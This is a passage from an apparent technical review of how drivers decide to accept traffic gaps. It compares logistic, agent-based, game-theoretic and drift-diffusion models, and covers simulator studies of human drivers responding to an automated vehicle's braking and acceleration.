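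Rerunning the model as the gap closes does not give the timing. Take the man from the Connecticut example with a 6-second gap in front of him. The model gives him an 84% chance of accepting. If he is still waiting two seconds later, 4 seconds are left, and the same formula gives 16%. But that is the chance that a driver accepts a new 4-second gap, not the chance that a driver who has already hesitated for two seconds will still go, and hesitant drivers are not a random sample. Running the formula ten times a second would be worse, because if the 84% applied afresh every tenth of a second, nearly everyone would have set off within 0.3 seconds. A regression can predict timing if researchers fit it to short slices of time, as a later section explains, but then each row of data represents a moment instead of a gap.

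The inputs have the same problem as the outcome. Farah and Toledo's passing model fixes the size of the gap at the moment the driver meets the vehicle at the front of the gap, so the model can't update it as the situation changes.

Drivers sometimes abandon an overtaking after accepting the gap. Farah went back to the simulator experiment and analysed 670 overtakings, 116 of which drivers abandoned after moving fully into the oncoming lane. The median gap was 22 seconds for the abandoned overtakings and 27 seconds for the completed ones. In more than half of the abandoned attempts, the driver returned to their own lane less than 3 seconds before a collision would have occurred. Farah fitted another logistic regression to predict which overtakings would be abandoned, and this time gender was significant, along with age, gap size and road curvature. This model covers a decision that the acceptance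 model leaves out, but it also predicts only a yes or no, so an AV could not use it to predict when a driver would turn back.

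## Agent-based and game-theoretic models: two road users reacting to each other

The models described so far represent the approaching vehicle only by its distance and speed, and only the person judging the gap makes a decision. But the approaching driver may brake to let her in or speed up to keep her out, and her decision may depend on which she expects. Agent-based models can represent both drivers, although some represent only one.

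### A critical gap built from three times

The left-turn model in the report by Rakha and colleagues first appeared in *Agent-Based Framework for Modeling Gap Acceptance Behavior of Drivers Turning Left* (Zohdy and Rakha, 2012). The turning driver is the model's only agent. Oncoming traffic is represented by recorded gaps, which don't change in response to the driver. The game theory in the report's title refers to a separate system for coordinating automated vehicles.

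The agent's critical gap is the sum of three times:

critical gap = travel time to the conflict point + time to clear it + safety buffer

The travel time comes from physics. At each time step, the model takes the force the engine can deliver, capped by the grip of the tyres, subtracts air, rolling and slope resistance, and divides by the car's mass to get the acceleration. These are the results for a 2006 Honda Civic that starts from a standstill, with the first conflict point 9 metres past the stop line:

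| | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 2.3 s | 2.6 s |
| Time to clear | 0.6 s | 0.7 s |
| Safety buffer | 1.0 s | 2.3 s |
| Critical gap | 3.9 s | 5.5 s |

(The wet column is off by 0.1 seconds because of rounding.) Most of the effect of rain comes from the buffer, which the physics doesn't explain. Zohdy and Rakha estimated the buffer from 301 accepted gaps they filmed at a signalized junction in Christiansburg, Virginia. The average driver cleared the conflict point 3.7 seconds before the next oncoming car arrived. To approximate the smallest buffer drivers would tolerate, they grouped the accepted gaps by travel time and took the 5th percentile of the buffer in each group. For dry roads, this gave a buffer of 1.99 − 0.40 × travel time, with a minimum of 0.5 seconds.

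In the fitted line, a shorter travel time goes with a longer buffer. The paper says the line confirms its prediction that drivers who accelerate hard need a shorter buffer, but the slope has the opposite sign. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because in a gap of a given length each extra second of travel leaves one second less of buffer.

Zohdy and Rakha call the critical gap driver-specific, but they found that passenger cars differ so little that one typical car can represent them all. So in practice, they assign the same critical gap to drivers facing the same conflict point in the same weather.

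### What 90% correct means here

Zohdy and Rakha compared the agent with a logistic model whose inputs were gap size, waiting time and rain. They fitted both to the Christiansburg data and then applied them to a junction in Orlando, Florida. The table gives the percentage of decisions that each model predicted correctly:

| | Christiansburg: logistic | Christiansburg: agent | Orlando: logistic | Orlando: agent |
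|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted gaps | 64% | 94% | 49% | 94% |
| Rejected gaps | 98% | 88% | 98% | 88% |
| All gaps | 95% | 89% | 87% | 90% |

They consider the agent superior because it scores about 90% throughout. But drivers at Christiansburg rejected 2,429 of the 2,730 gaps, so a model that always predicted rejection would score 89% there and 78% in Orlando.

The 94% for accepted gaps is more interesting, but at Christiansburg it mostly reflects how the buffer was defined. If the buffer is the 5th percentile among accepted gaps, about 95% of them should exceed it. The same result in Orlando, however, is evidence that the model transfers to another junction.

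Zohdy and Rakha's comparison is weaker evidence against logistic regression, because it is mostly a comparison of two thresholds and provides little evidence about agents. In dry weather, the critical gap for a driver who has just arrived is 7.1 seconds in the logistic model and 3.9 seconds in the agent model. The logistic model's gap is longer because Zohdy and Rakha counted a gap as accepted only if its predicted probability was at least 50%. With a cut-off of 8%, the logistic model's critical gap would also be 3.9 seconds, and the two models would make nearly the same predictions.

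### A game between two drivers

Game theory represents the other driver as well. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player for every combination of actions. Suppose a driver wants to turn left across an oncoming car. The payoffs below are invented, with the turning driver's first:

| | Oncoming driver continues | Oncoming driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | −7, −7 | 2, −1 |
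| Wait | 0, 1 | −1, −1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. This game has two equilibria in which neither driver randomizes: she turns and he yields, or she waits and he continues. The theory doesn't determine which one the drivers will reach. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that many driving games have several equilibria, and calls for tests of whether simulated drivers choose among them realistically.

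There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both drivers randomize. A driver randomizes only if both actions have the same expected payoff. Let q be the probability that he yields:

her payoff from turning = 2q − 7(1 − q) = 9q − 7

her payoff from waiting = −q

These are equal when q = 0.7. Now let p be the probability that she turns:

his payoff from continuing = −7p + (1 − p) = 1 − 8p

his payoff from yielding = −1

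These are equal when p = 0.25. So she turns 25% of the time and he yields 70% of the time. Both hold back in 52.5% of encounters, and in 7.5% she turns while he keeps going.

The gap affects behavior through the payoffs. If a longer gap reduces the loss from a clash from 7 to 3 for both drivers, she turns 50% of the time. With the original gap, if she is late for work and getting through first is worth 5 to her instead of 2, she still turns 25% of the time, but he yields only 54% of the time. Her probability of turning has to keep him indifferent between yielding and going, so it depends only on his payoffs. It's hard to believe that being in a hurry wouldn't change how often a driver turns.

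### Merging onto a freeway

Kang and Rakha (2017), in *Game Theoretical Approach to Model Decision Making for Merging Maneuvers*, model merging in real traffic as a game between a driver joining a freeway and the following driver, who is coming up behind in the target lane. The merging driver can move over now, wait to enter behind the following driver, or try for a gap further ahead. The following driver can yield or close the gap to block the merge. The payoffs cover travel time, collision avoidance, travel efficiency, the acceleration expected of the following driver, and how much of the merging lane is left.

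Nobody can observe payoffs, so Kang and Rakha estimate the payoff weights with two nested calculations. The inner one uses a trial set of weights to compute the equilibrium for every recorded merge. The outer one adjusts the weights to bring the equilibria closer to what the drivers did. *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* (Kang and Rakha, 2020) does this by minimizing the sum of 1 − pq over all merges, where p and q are the equilibrium probabilities of the actions the two drivers took. If the equilibrium gave the merging driver an 80% chance of moving over and the other driver a 90% chance of yielding, and both did so, that merge adds 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28 to the sum.

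The 2017 model predicted 84% of decisions correctly on independent data. The 2020 version, with simpler payoffs for safety and for running out of lane, reached 86%. Kang and Rakha fitted the 2020 version to 685 observations from half an hour one morning on the Hollywood Freeway and tested it on 819 from the next 15 minutes. The test data were held out, but they came from the same road in much the same traffic.

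The accuracy also depends on how the researchers labelled the data. They inferred each driver's choice from the recorded positions, then reviewed the labels and changed those that didn't seem to match the driver's intention. A driver who closes a gap without noticing the merging car could therefore count as blocking it. The researchers also warn that some combinations of actions were much rarer than others. As at Christiansburg, a model could therefore score well mainly by predicting the common outcomes correctly.

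### Why replanning gives only an indirect response time

Both versions repeat the game until the driver merges, and the 2020 version does so every half second. This is similar to, but simpler than, receding-horizon control, in which the agent keeps replanning several seconds ahead. With either method, if an AV brakes, the next calculation uses its new speed and may change the decision from "wait" to "go". This is why agent-based models are marked "yes" for dynamic updating.

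If a model recalculates the driver's best option at fixed intervals, her response time depends partly on the length of the interval, and not on how long she takes to decide. Suppose an AV brakes, and turning becomes the better option 1.3 seconds after the driver first sees the AV. She turns at 1.3 seconds if the model recalculates every 0.1 seconds, at 1.5 seconds if it recalculates every 0.5 seconds, and at 2 seconds if it recalculates every second. If turning is the better option from the start, she turns immediately, even if it is only slightly better than waiting.

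*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (2026) has each driver perceive the other vehicles after a fixed delay, which slows reactions. But this can't explain why some choices take longer than others, as rejections did in Sevenster and colleagues' measurements.

Kang and Rakha's 2020 model also adds up the payoffs from successive rounds to stop decisions from flipping back and forth. In the best-fitting version, each round counts 1.4 times as much as the one before. This version predicted the field data no better than treating each round separately.

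### Drivers who communicate

In *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) object to three assumptions in traffic games: that drivers rationally maximize a payoff, that they don't communicate, and that they choose from a short list of actions. They also doubt that drivers have full information about each other's strategies. To work out the equilibrium in the game above, a driver needs to know the other driver's payoffs, which may depend on things she can't see, such as whether he is late for work.

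These objections apply more to the usual traffic models than to game theory as a whole. Game theorists have ways to model players who are unsure of each other's payoffs, and Kang and Rakha mention a lane-changing model that uses one. Game theorists have also long studied signalling games, in which one player's action reveals something about that player.

The 2026 model addresses the third objection too, by using continuous acceleration and steering. Its calibration was less successful. The researchers could not determine from recordings of four intersections in Washington, D.C. how heavily drivers weigh a possible conflict, and the simulated vehicles collided in 43% of tight conflicts. The collisions stopped after the researchers set the undetermined weights from safety and comfort targets and strengthened a term that penalizes contact. But the weight drivers give to a conflict is central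 to gap acceptance, and in this model it comes from design targets instead of observed behaviour.

Siebinga and colleagues propose an alternative model without an equilibrium. Each driver has a plan for the next 4 seconds that balances comfort against a preferred speed. She also has a belief about where the other vehicle will be, represented by a probability distribution for each of 16 moments. The plan and belief together determine the risk of collision she perceives. As long as the risk stays below her personal threshold, she keeps to her plan. If it rises above that, she looks for an acceptable plan close to the old one, such as braking a little harder, and considers a different strategy only if that fails. The other driver sees her brake and updates his belief, so she communicates her plan through her motion. A driver with a high threshold tends to carry on and leave the other to resolve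 the conflict.

Siebinga and colleagues tested a version of the model in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023). Nine pairs of people drove towards a point where two lanes became one, at about 10 m/s and on course to collide. They could accelerate and brake but not steer, and neither driver had right of way. The researchers gave each simulated driver an upper and a lower risk threshold, which they fitted to the behaviour of the corresponding person. In 990 trials, the human pairs collided 28 times and the simulated pairs 29 times. In trials without a collision, the average gap at the merge point was 4.5 metres for people and 4.8 metres for the model. The model also reproduced the tendency of some drivers to do most of what was needed to avoid a collision.

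The model was less accurate about individual gaps, which ranged from 0 to 9 metres for the same pair in the same condition. It also occasionally brought a car to a complete stop, which the participants never did. Siebinga and colleagues compared the model with the same trials they had used to set its thresholds, and they chose ten other parameters by hand. Each participant also met the same partner 110 times and could learn their habits, whereas an AV usually meets strangers.

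This model handles timing better than a replayed game does. A driver changes her plan when the perceived risk crosses her threshold, so when she does so depends on how the situation develops and how much risk she tolerates.

### Do people play the Nash equilibrium?

Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, tested equilibrium predictions directly. They linked a driving simulator to a room-sized pedestrian simulator so 32 drivers and 32 pedestrians could meet in pairs at zebra crossings and unmarked crossings. The car was 3 to 7 seconds away when the pedestrian reached the kerb. They told both people to imagine they were late for an important meeting. Each pair completed 40 trials.

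They took one set of payoffs from an earlier model, based on risk and lost time, and wrote another that also took account of who had priority. They solved each in two ways, by computing the mixed Nash equilibrium and by using a dual accumulator from behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play games. In the dual accumulator, both players start with no preference and update the value of each action step by step:

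new value = γ × old value + (1 − γ) × expected payoff, given what the other player currently seems likely to do

After each step, the values determine new probabilities, with better actions more likely but not certain. The process stops when the probabilities settle.

In the invented left-turn game, with moderate randomness (λ = 1 in their formula) and γ = 0.9, her probability of turning initially drops from 50% to 38% because the payoff for a clash is so low. But he also becomes more likely to yield, which makes turning more attractive to her. By the end of the process, she turns 95% of the time and he almost always yields. In the mixed equilibrium for the same payoffs, she turned only 25% of the time.

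The dual accumulator with the new payoffs predicted best. Its typical error in the probability that the pedestrian crossed first was 70% lower than the baseline's at zebra crossings and 67% lower at unmarked ones. The baseline used the old payoffs as well as the Nash solution, so these reductions reflect changes to both the payoffs and the solution method. When both models used the new payoffs and only the solution method differed, the Nash version predicted worst of all the models at unmarked crossings and the dual accumulator predicted best. Ordinary logistic regression, which does not model a second player, came second overall, ahead of both Nash models.

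Kalantari and colleagues conclude that road users don't behave as the Nash equilibrium predicts. Their evidence counts strongly against the mixed equilibrium, but less against Nash equilibria in general. Nine of the 32 pedestrians crossed first in every zebra trial, and a pair in which the pedestrian always goes and the driver always waits is playing one of the game's other two equilibria. Kalantari and colleagues also compared the models on the same trials they used to fit them, so the size of the improvement might not carry over to new pairs.

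Behavioural game theory therefore keeps the payoffs but doesn't assume that road users are perfectly rational. When the dual accumulator settles, it reaches a quantal response equilibrium, in which each action's value equals its expected payoff and better actions are more likely but not certain. Arbis and Dixit (2019) fitted a quantal response equilibrium to drivers merging onto freeways, let the payoffs vary with vehicle type and traffic conditions, and checked the model on separate test data. Other researchers change the payoffs. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a roundabout model in which losses count for more than gains of the same size.

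The dual accumulator also gives a decision time, measured as the number of steps it takes to settle, which varies between situations. Kalantari and colleagues compared this with how long pedestrians took to start crossing and found a correlation of 0.21, which accounts for less than 5% of the variation. The steps don't correspond to seconds, and the payoffs are fixed at the start of the encounter, so the calculation would not change if an AV braked halfway through. The Commotions model, which is tested against machine learning in a later section, combines beliefs about the other road user with evidence that builds up as the situation changes.

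## Cognitive models: evidence building up during a left turn

The drift-diffusion model produces both a choice and a response time from a single process. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed it in 1978 as a theory of memory retrieval, and most tests of it since have used laboratory tasks in which people judge something that, unlike an oncoming car, stays the same while they look at it. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022) adapted the model to drivers turning left and designed an experiment to collect data for fitting it.

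### The experiment

Sixteen people drove through a simulated city, with a large screen, a steering wheel and pedals. Spoken directions sent them left at 15 of the 25 junctions on each route. They had to stop fully at the line, and at that instant a car appeared on the far side of the junction, 90, 120 or 150 metres away and 4, 5 or 6 seconds from arriving. It kept a constant speed, which followed from the other two values:

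| Distance | TTA 4 s | TTA 5 s | TTA 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 81 km/h | 65 km/h | 54 km/h |
| 120 m | 108 km/h | 86 km/h | 72 km/h |
| 150 m | 135 km/h | 108 km/h | 90 km/h |

The driver could turn ahead of the car ("go") or let it pass first ("stay"). Response time was the time from the car's appearance to the driver's first press on the gas pedal.

Drivers went in 47% of the 1,878 turns that Zgonnikov and colleagues analysed. They went more often when the TTA or the distance was longer. TTA is the same within each column of the table, so a longer distance there means a faster car. At the same TTA, then, drivers were more willing to turn in front of a faster car. We would expect this if they judge distance better than speed.

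Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024) report in *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles* that "go" responses in this experiment took about 0.6 seconds on average. Drivers took longer to set off when TTA was longer, even though a longer TTA made going the easier choice. Distance had no clear effect on response time.

In *Cognitive modeling of decision making in human drivers*, a talk about an early version with seven drivers, Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula predicted that response times would fall as gaps grew, because strong evidence for turning should lead to a fast response. Response times rose instead, and the talk then introduces the model to explain the rise. The model's success in reproducing the rise is therefore weaker evidence for it than if it had predicted the rise in advance.

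### The equations

The model tracks one quantity, x, which is the evidence for going minus the evidence for staying. It starts at zero, so there is no starting bias, and changes from moment to moment:

dx = α((TTA + βd) − θ)dt + dW

Here d is the distance to the oncoming car, and dW is random noise. Everything before dW is the drift. TTA and d are the current values, so the drift changes as the car approaches. The evidence tends to rise while the combined gap TTA + βd is above θ, and to fall once the gap is below θ.

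The driver goes when x reaches an upper boundary and stays when x reaches a lower one. The boundaries are at +b and −b, where

b = b₀ / (1 + exp(−k(TTA − τ)))

This is the same S-shaped curve that logistic regression uses. When the driver has plenty of time, b is close to b₀, and it shrinks towards zero as the car gets near. The reasoning is that a driver with little time has to decide on less evidence, or she will miss the chance to turn.

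The response time is the time x takes to reach a boundary plus a non-decision time, which covers seeing the car and moving the foot. Its length varies from turn to turn according to a bell curve. That makes eight parameters in all, listed here with invented values for a worked example:

| Parameter | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Strength of the gap's influence relative to the noise (at 0, choices are random) | 1 |
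| β | Seconds of TTA that one metre of distance is worth | 0.05 |
| θ | Combined gap at which the evidence favours neither option | 11 s |
| b₀ | Height of the boundaries when there is plenty of time | 1.2 |
| k | How sharply the boundaries shrink as TTA falls | 1 |
| τ | TTA at which the boundaries are half as high as b₀ | 5 s |
| μ | Average non-decision time | 0.3 s |
| σ | Spread of the non-decision time | 0.1 s |

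θ resembles a critical gap but is slightly different. If a gap starts exactly at θ, it is below θ a moment later, and the evidence begins to favour staying. The critical gap must therefore be somewhat above θ.

### One simulated decision

Suppose the car appears 120 metres away with a TTA of 6 seconds, so it is travelling at 20 m/s. The combined gap is 6 + 0.05 × 120 = 12 seconds, which is 1 second above θ, and the drift is 1. A computer can simulate the decision in steps of 0.1 seconds. At each step, it adds to the evidence a tenth of the drift and a random number with a standard deviation of 0.32 (the square root of 0.1).

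| Time | TTA | Distance | Drift | Added by drift | Added by noise | Evidence | Boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 6.0 s | 120 m | 1.0 | | | 0 | ±0.88 |
| 0.1 s | 5.9 s | 118 m | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | ±0.85 |
| 0.2 s | 5.8 s | 116 m | 0.6 | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.36 | ±0.83 |
| 0.3 s | 5.7 s | 114 m | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.67 | ±0.80 |
| 0.4 s | 5.6 s | 112 m | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.81 | ±0.77 |

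After 0.4 seconds, the evidence has passed the upper boundary and the driver decides to go. If the boundaries had stayed at ±0.88, she would not yet have decided. She presses the pedal 0.7 seconds after the car appeared if her non-decision time on this turn is 0.3 seconds.

Noise accounted for 0.53 of the 0.81, so on another turn with the same gap she might well stay. If she had still been undecided at 0.5 seconds, the drift would have been zero, and after that the evidence would have favoured staying. Running the simulation thousands of times gives the share of "go" decisions and the spread of their timing.

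### Why the boundaries have to shrink

Zgonnikov and colleagues compared their model with two simpler ones. In the first, the drift and the boundaries stay constant during a decision. In the second, the drift changes as the gap closes, but the boundaries stay constant. Both simpler models fitted the choices as accurately as the full model but failed to reproduce the rise in response time with TTA.

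It isn't surprising that the simpler models fit the choices. If the drift and the boundaries are constant, the probability of going works out as

P(go) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bα(TTA + βd − θ)))

This is ordinary logistic regression with TTA and distance as inputs. The weight on TTA is 2bα, so we can estimate only the product of b and α from choices alone. A careful driver who judges gaps poorly and a hasty driver who judges them well could accept the same gaps, but they would take different amounts of time to decide, so response times can be used to distinguish models that predict the same choices.

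For the same constant case, with drift v, the average decision time is

average decision time = (b / v) × tanh(bv)

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as bv increases. The next table uses the example values for a car 150 metres away. To keep the formula usable, it freezes the drift and boundaries at their starting values. The times leave out the 0.3 seconds of non-decision time.

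| TTA | Drift | Boundaries fixed at ±0.60 | Boundaries set by TTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 0.5 | 0.35 s | 0.10 s |
| 5 s | 1.5 | 0.29 s | 0.29 s |
| 6 s | 2.5 | 0.22 s | 0.34 s |

With fixed boundaries, stronger evidence reaches the boundary sooner, so "go" decisions are faster for larger gaps. When the boundaries depend on TTA, a longer TTA also sets them further apart, which can outweigh the stronger drift and slow the decision. Varying only the drift as the car approaches doesn't produce this slowing, because a car with a longer TTA still gives stronger evidence at every moment.

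Zgonnikov and colleagues write that fixed boundaries generally predict faster "go" decisions for larger gaps, but this follows from the formula only while the drift is positive. At 90 metres, the same example values give drifts of −2.5, −1.5 and −0.5, and the fixed-boundary times rise from 0.22 to 0.35 seconds. The few drivers who go in such conditions do so because early noise pushed the evidence to the boundary before the drift could pull it back. With a fixed boundary, response times can therefore rise with TTA at short distances, but they fall at long distances, where most of the "go" decisions are. In the group averages, response time rose with TTA overall.

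The comparison shows that the strength of the evidence alone doesn't explain why drivers respond more slowly when they have more time. It less strongly supports a shrinking boundary as the cause. Drivers may instead move the foot faster when the car is close, which would affect the non-decision time, but the model assumes that this time doesn't depend on TTA. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, note that urgency could also act through the drift, and report mixed support for shrinking boundaries in other traffic tasks.

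### Fitting sixteen drivers, and nine held-out tests

Each person made enough turns for Zgonnikov and colleagues to fit the model to each driver separately. Some drivers decided almost entirely by distance, while distance had relatively little effect on others, and the model could reproduce both patterns with different parameter values. It fitted one driver's choices poorly but captured the average response times of all sixteen drivers.

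They also fitted the model to the group average. It matched the full spread of response times in eight of the nine combinations of TTA and distance. In the ninth, with a TTA of 4 seconds and a distance of 90 metres, the sixteen drivers accepted the gap only 11 times in total, too few to show a spread.

A model with eight parameters might fit well just because it is flexible, so they ran nine held-out tests on the group averages. In each test, they left out one combination, fitted the model to the other eight, and predicted the share of "go" decisions and the average response time for the one left out. The predictions were somewhat worse than the fits to the full data but still followed the observed pattern.

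The response-time prediction was furthest off at 4 seconds and 150 metres, where the car was doing 135 km/h. Zgonnikov and colleagues take this as a sign of some overfitting and that such a fast car is near the limit of what the model can handle. The error may also be largest there simply because this combination is at a corner of the three-by-three grid, so the model had to extrapolate from milder conditions. For the middle combination, it only had to interpolate between neighbours on every side.

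These tests used new gaps but the same sixteen people. The fits to individuals suggest that the group average would poorly predict how some new drivers behave.

### What the experiment could not measure

A driver who decides to stay does nothing visible at that moment, so "stay" decisions have no response times. The lower boundary therefore affects the fit only through how often drivers stayed and which "go" decisions remained to be timed. Zgonnikov and colleagues considered asking drivers to press a button but decided against it, because pressing a button is less automatic than pressing the gas pedal and might have changed the decisions.

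Zgonnikov and colleagues estimate that drivers may also have changed their minds in up to 15% of "go" trials, accelerating soon after seeing the car and then stopping short. But a driver who has decided to stay may also creep forward to be ready for when the car has passed, and the two can't be told apart in the recordings. The model doesn't allow for changes of mind, because the decision is final once the evidence reaches a boundary. It also doesn't predict how hard the driver accelerates afterwards, which an AV would need to know to judge whether the driver will clear its path.

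The drivers were between 22 and 34 years old, so the fitted values are weak evidence about older people. The sudden appearance of the car is a more basic departure from real traffic. It lets the experimenters measure response time from the exact moment the evidence begins. On a real road, a driver usually watches oncoming traffic while slowing down and may have half decided by the time she stops. A model that starts every decision at zero leaves out this earlier evidence.

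### Confidence as a third measurement

In *Are you sure?*, Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024) dealt with two of these problems in a new simulator experiment with 17 drivers. A truck stood in front of the driver at the junction and then drove off, revealing the oncoming car, which was 70 or 90 metres and 5.5 or 6.5 seconds away. Drivers pressed one button for "go" or another for "wait" as soon as they had decided. After the turn, they rated their confidence in the decision from 1 to 5.

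The buttons gave response times for both decisions, and both rose with TTA and with distance. Bontje and Zgonnikov report no evidence that the averages for "go" and "wait" differed. However, the coefficient they cite is the difference at a TTA and distance of zero, far outside the range the drivers saw. At 6 seconds and 80 metres, the middle of that range, their regression gives 1.65 seconds for "go" and 2.38 seconds for "wait". Sevenster and colleagues found the same difference of 0.7 seconds between acceptances and rejections in overtaking.

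A drift-diffusion model can produce slower rejections without any special assumption. As in the simulated trial, the evidence may favour "go" at first and "wait" only as the car gets closer, so decisions to wait tend to come later.

The button times correlated only weakly (0.28) with when drivers pressed the gas pedal. Many drivers had begun pressing the pedal while the truck still blocked their view. This was probably less of a problem in the 2022 experiment, where the drivers had only just stopped when the car appeared, but it is a reason to be cautious about using pedal presses to measure when drivers decide.

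Because response time now rose with distance as well, Bontje and Zgonnikov let the boundaries shrink with the combined gap instead of TTA alone. They also tried a race model, in which evidence for each option builds up separately and the first to reach its own boundary wins:

dx_go = α_go(TTA + βd − θ)dt + dW_go

dx_wait = −α_wait(TTA + βd − θ)dt + dW_wait

The race model fitted the choices and response times slightly better than the drift-diffusion model (an error score of 1.45 against 1.53), but it has more parameters (ten against seven). These data gave no good reason to prefer either model.

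The drift-diffusion model's fitted average non-decision time seems oddly long at 1.51 seconds, more than twice the average total response time in the 2022 experiment. If it is right, the decision would account for only a small part of a typical "go" response. Having to report the decision with a button may have added a step, as the 2022 team had feared.

The confidence ratings gave the two models something else to explain. Drivers who went were more confident when the gap was larger, and drivers who waited were less confident when it was larger. Slower decisions of either kind went with lower confidence. Bontje and Zgonnikov assumed that a rating depends on the evidence in a simple way:

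confidence = c₀ + c₁ × V

In the drift-diffusion model, V is the evidence in favour of the chosen option. In the race model, V is higher the less evidence there is for the option that lost. They took V either at the moment of decision or one second later, with evidence still accumulating in between, and fitted c₀ and c₁ separately for "go" and "wait". These are the typical errors in the predicted ratings, in points on the five-point scale:

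| | Drift-diffusion | Race |
|---|---|---|
| V at the decision | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| V one second later | 0.11 | 0.27 |

A single accumulator that keeps running after the decision performed best. At the moment of decision, the evidence in a drift-diffusion model is always equal to the boundary, so V can vary only as much as the boundary does. A second later, the evidence has probably either risen further, if the driver accepted a large gap, or drifted back towards "go", if she rejected one. These changes match the pattern in the ratings.

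The result rests on little data, though. Errors as small as a tenth of a point almost certainly refer to averages. Two distances, two TTAs and two decisions give only eight averages, and each model has four constants fitted to them. Drivers also gave their ratings after completing the turn, about 3 seconds after first seeing the car if they went and about 6 seconds if they waited. By then they knew the outcome, and a driver who had just turned safely may have felt surer than when she pressed the button. Bontje and Zgonnikov acknowledge that drivers may not have been able to ignore the outcome.

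If evidence keeps accumulating after a decision, it could explain why drivers change their minds. In 3.4% of decisions, drivers pressed one button and then did the opposite, and in 84% of those cases they had pressed "go" and then waited. Continued accumulation would tend to produce reversals in that direction, because the gap keeps closing after the driver decides. Bontje and Zgonnikov excluded these turns from their analysis, so they did not test whether their model predicts them.

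## Drivers facing an automated vehicle that changes speed

The oncoming car in the 2022 left-turn experiment always kept a constant speed. An AV can brake or accelerate while a driver is deciding, so later experiments changed its speed during the decision, first for left turns and then for overtaking. Brief braking affected drivers' decisions about turning left but had no detectable effect on their decisions about overtaking.

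### A brief slowdown before a left turn

For the nudging study, Zgonnikov and colleagues recruited 19 drivers aged 22 to 28. At each junction in the simulator they stopped behind a truck, which then drove off and revealed an AV with empty seats. The AV was 80 metres away with a TTA of 4.5 or 5.5 seconds, and it had the right of way. After a quarter of a second at constant speed, it carried out one of five manoeuvres over the next two seconds. A "nudge" here is a change of speed that the AV immediately reverses. The coefficients come from a logistic regression on 3,800 decisions, and the shifts in critical gap follow from them as in the earlier section on logistic models:

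| Manoeuvre | First second | Next second | Coefficient | Shift in critical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long deceleration | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² | 1.50 | −0.82 s |
| Deceleration nudge | −4 m/s² | +4 m/s² | 0.50 | −0.27 s |
| Constant speed | 0 | 0 | | |
| Acceleration nudge | +4 m/s² | −4 m/s² | −0.13 | +0.07 s |
| Long acceleration | +4 m/s² | +4 m/s² | −0.78 | +0.43 s |

The critical gap is 5.1 seconds when the AV drives at constant speed. At that gap, the driver has a 50% chance of going. A deceleration nudge raises this chance to 62%, and a long deceleration raises it to 82%.

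At the end of a deceleration nudge, the AV is back at its original speed and 4 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. This adds 0.22 seconds to the gap at the higher initial speed and 0.28 seconds at the lower one. The critical gap fell by 0.27 seconds, so drivers on average used roughly all of the added time. A driver who turns because of the nudge therefore has little extra room, and the AV may be accelerating towards her as she sets off.

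The acceleration nudge had no detectable effect, although Zgonnikov and colleagues had expected it to make drivers wait. The 95% confidence interval for its coefficient runs from about −0.40 to 0.14, so the effect could still be nearly as large as that of the deceleration nudge. It might be expected to be smaller, however, because losing 4 m/s changes TTA more than gaining 4 m/s does. Compared with constant speed, one second of braking lengthens the faster AV's TTA by 1.1 seconds, while one second of accelerating shortens it by only 0.7 seconds.

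Drivers pressed a button when they decided to stay, and their first press on the gas pedal marked a decision to go. "Go" responses were about a second faster than "stay" responses. Neither nudge measurably changed response times, but the long deceleration slowed "go" responses by 0.26 seconds, mostly when the TTA was 5.5 seconds.

Drivers could also press a button whenever the AV seemed "confusing, weird, or unintuitive". They pressed it mainly when the AV braked for the full two seconds and they had decided to stay. They also pressed it slightly more often for deceleration nudges than for constant speed.

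### Do drivers use the braking itself as evidence?

The 2022 model can already respond to braking, because a slower car has a longer TTA and a longer TTA increases the drift. Drivers might also treat the braking itself as a sign that the AV is giving way. To test this, Zgonnikov and colleagues added a term for the AV's acceleration, a:

drift = α(TTA + βd − θ − βₐa)

They fitted versions with and without this term, with and without a starting bias, and with fixed or shrinking boundaries. They fitted these only to the 1,782 usable decisions from the constant-speed and long manoeuvres, and kept the nudges as a held-out test. The table gives each version's Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where lower is better. BIC measures misfit and adds a penalty for each parameter, which is about 7.5 points with this many decisions.

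| | Fixed boundaries | Shrinking boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bias nor acceleration term | 5050 | 5072 |
| Acceleration term only | 5063 | 5090 |
| Starting bias only | 4610 | 4622 |
| Both | 4620 | 4638 |

Adding the acceleration term to the best version raises the BIC by 10, slightly more than a useless parameter would. The fitted βₐ was close to zero, so Zgonnikov and colleagues rejected the term. But the AV's acceleration never changed sign in the trials they fitted, so acceleration and the change in TTA largely varied together, and their effects are hard to separate. A similar cue has improved models of pedestrians, and Zgonnikov and colleagues suggest that the simulator's graphics or the longer distances may have made acceleration hard to see.

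The starting bias lowers the BIC by about 440 points. In the best version, the boundaries are at ±1.3 and the evidence starts at 0.87, two-thirds of the way to "go". The other fitted values are α = 0.55, β = 0.005 and θ = 6.8, so the initial drift for a TTA of 5.5 seconds is

0.55 × (5.5 + 0.005 × 80 − 6.8) = −0.5

The evidence therefore favours staying from the outset, even at the longer TTA. If the drift v and boundary b stayed at their initial values, a driver whose evidence starts at z would go with probability

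P(go) = (1 − exp(−2v(b + z))) / (1 − exp(−4vb))

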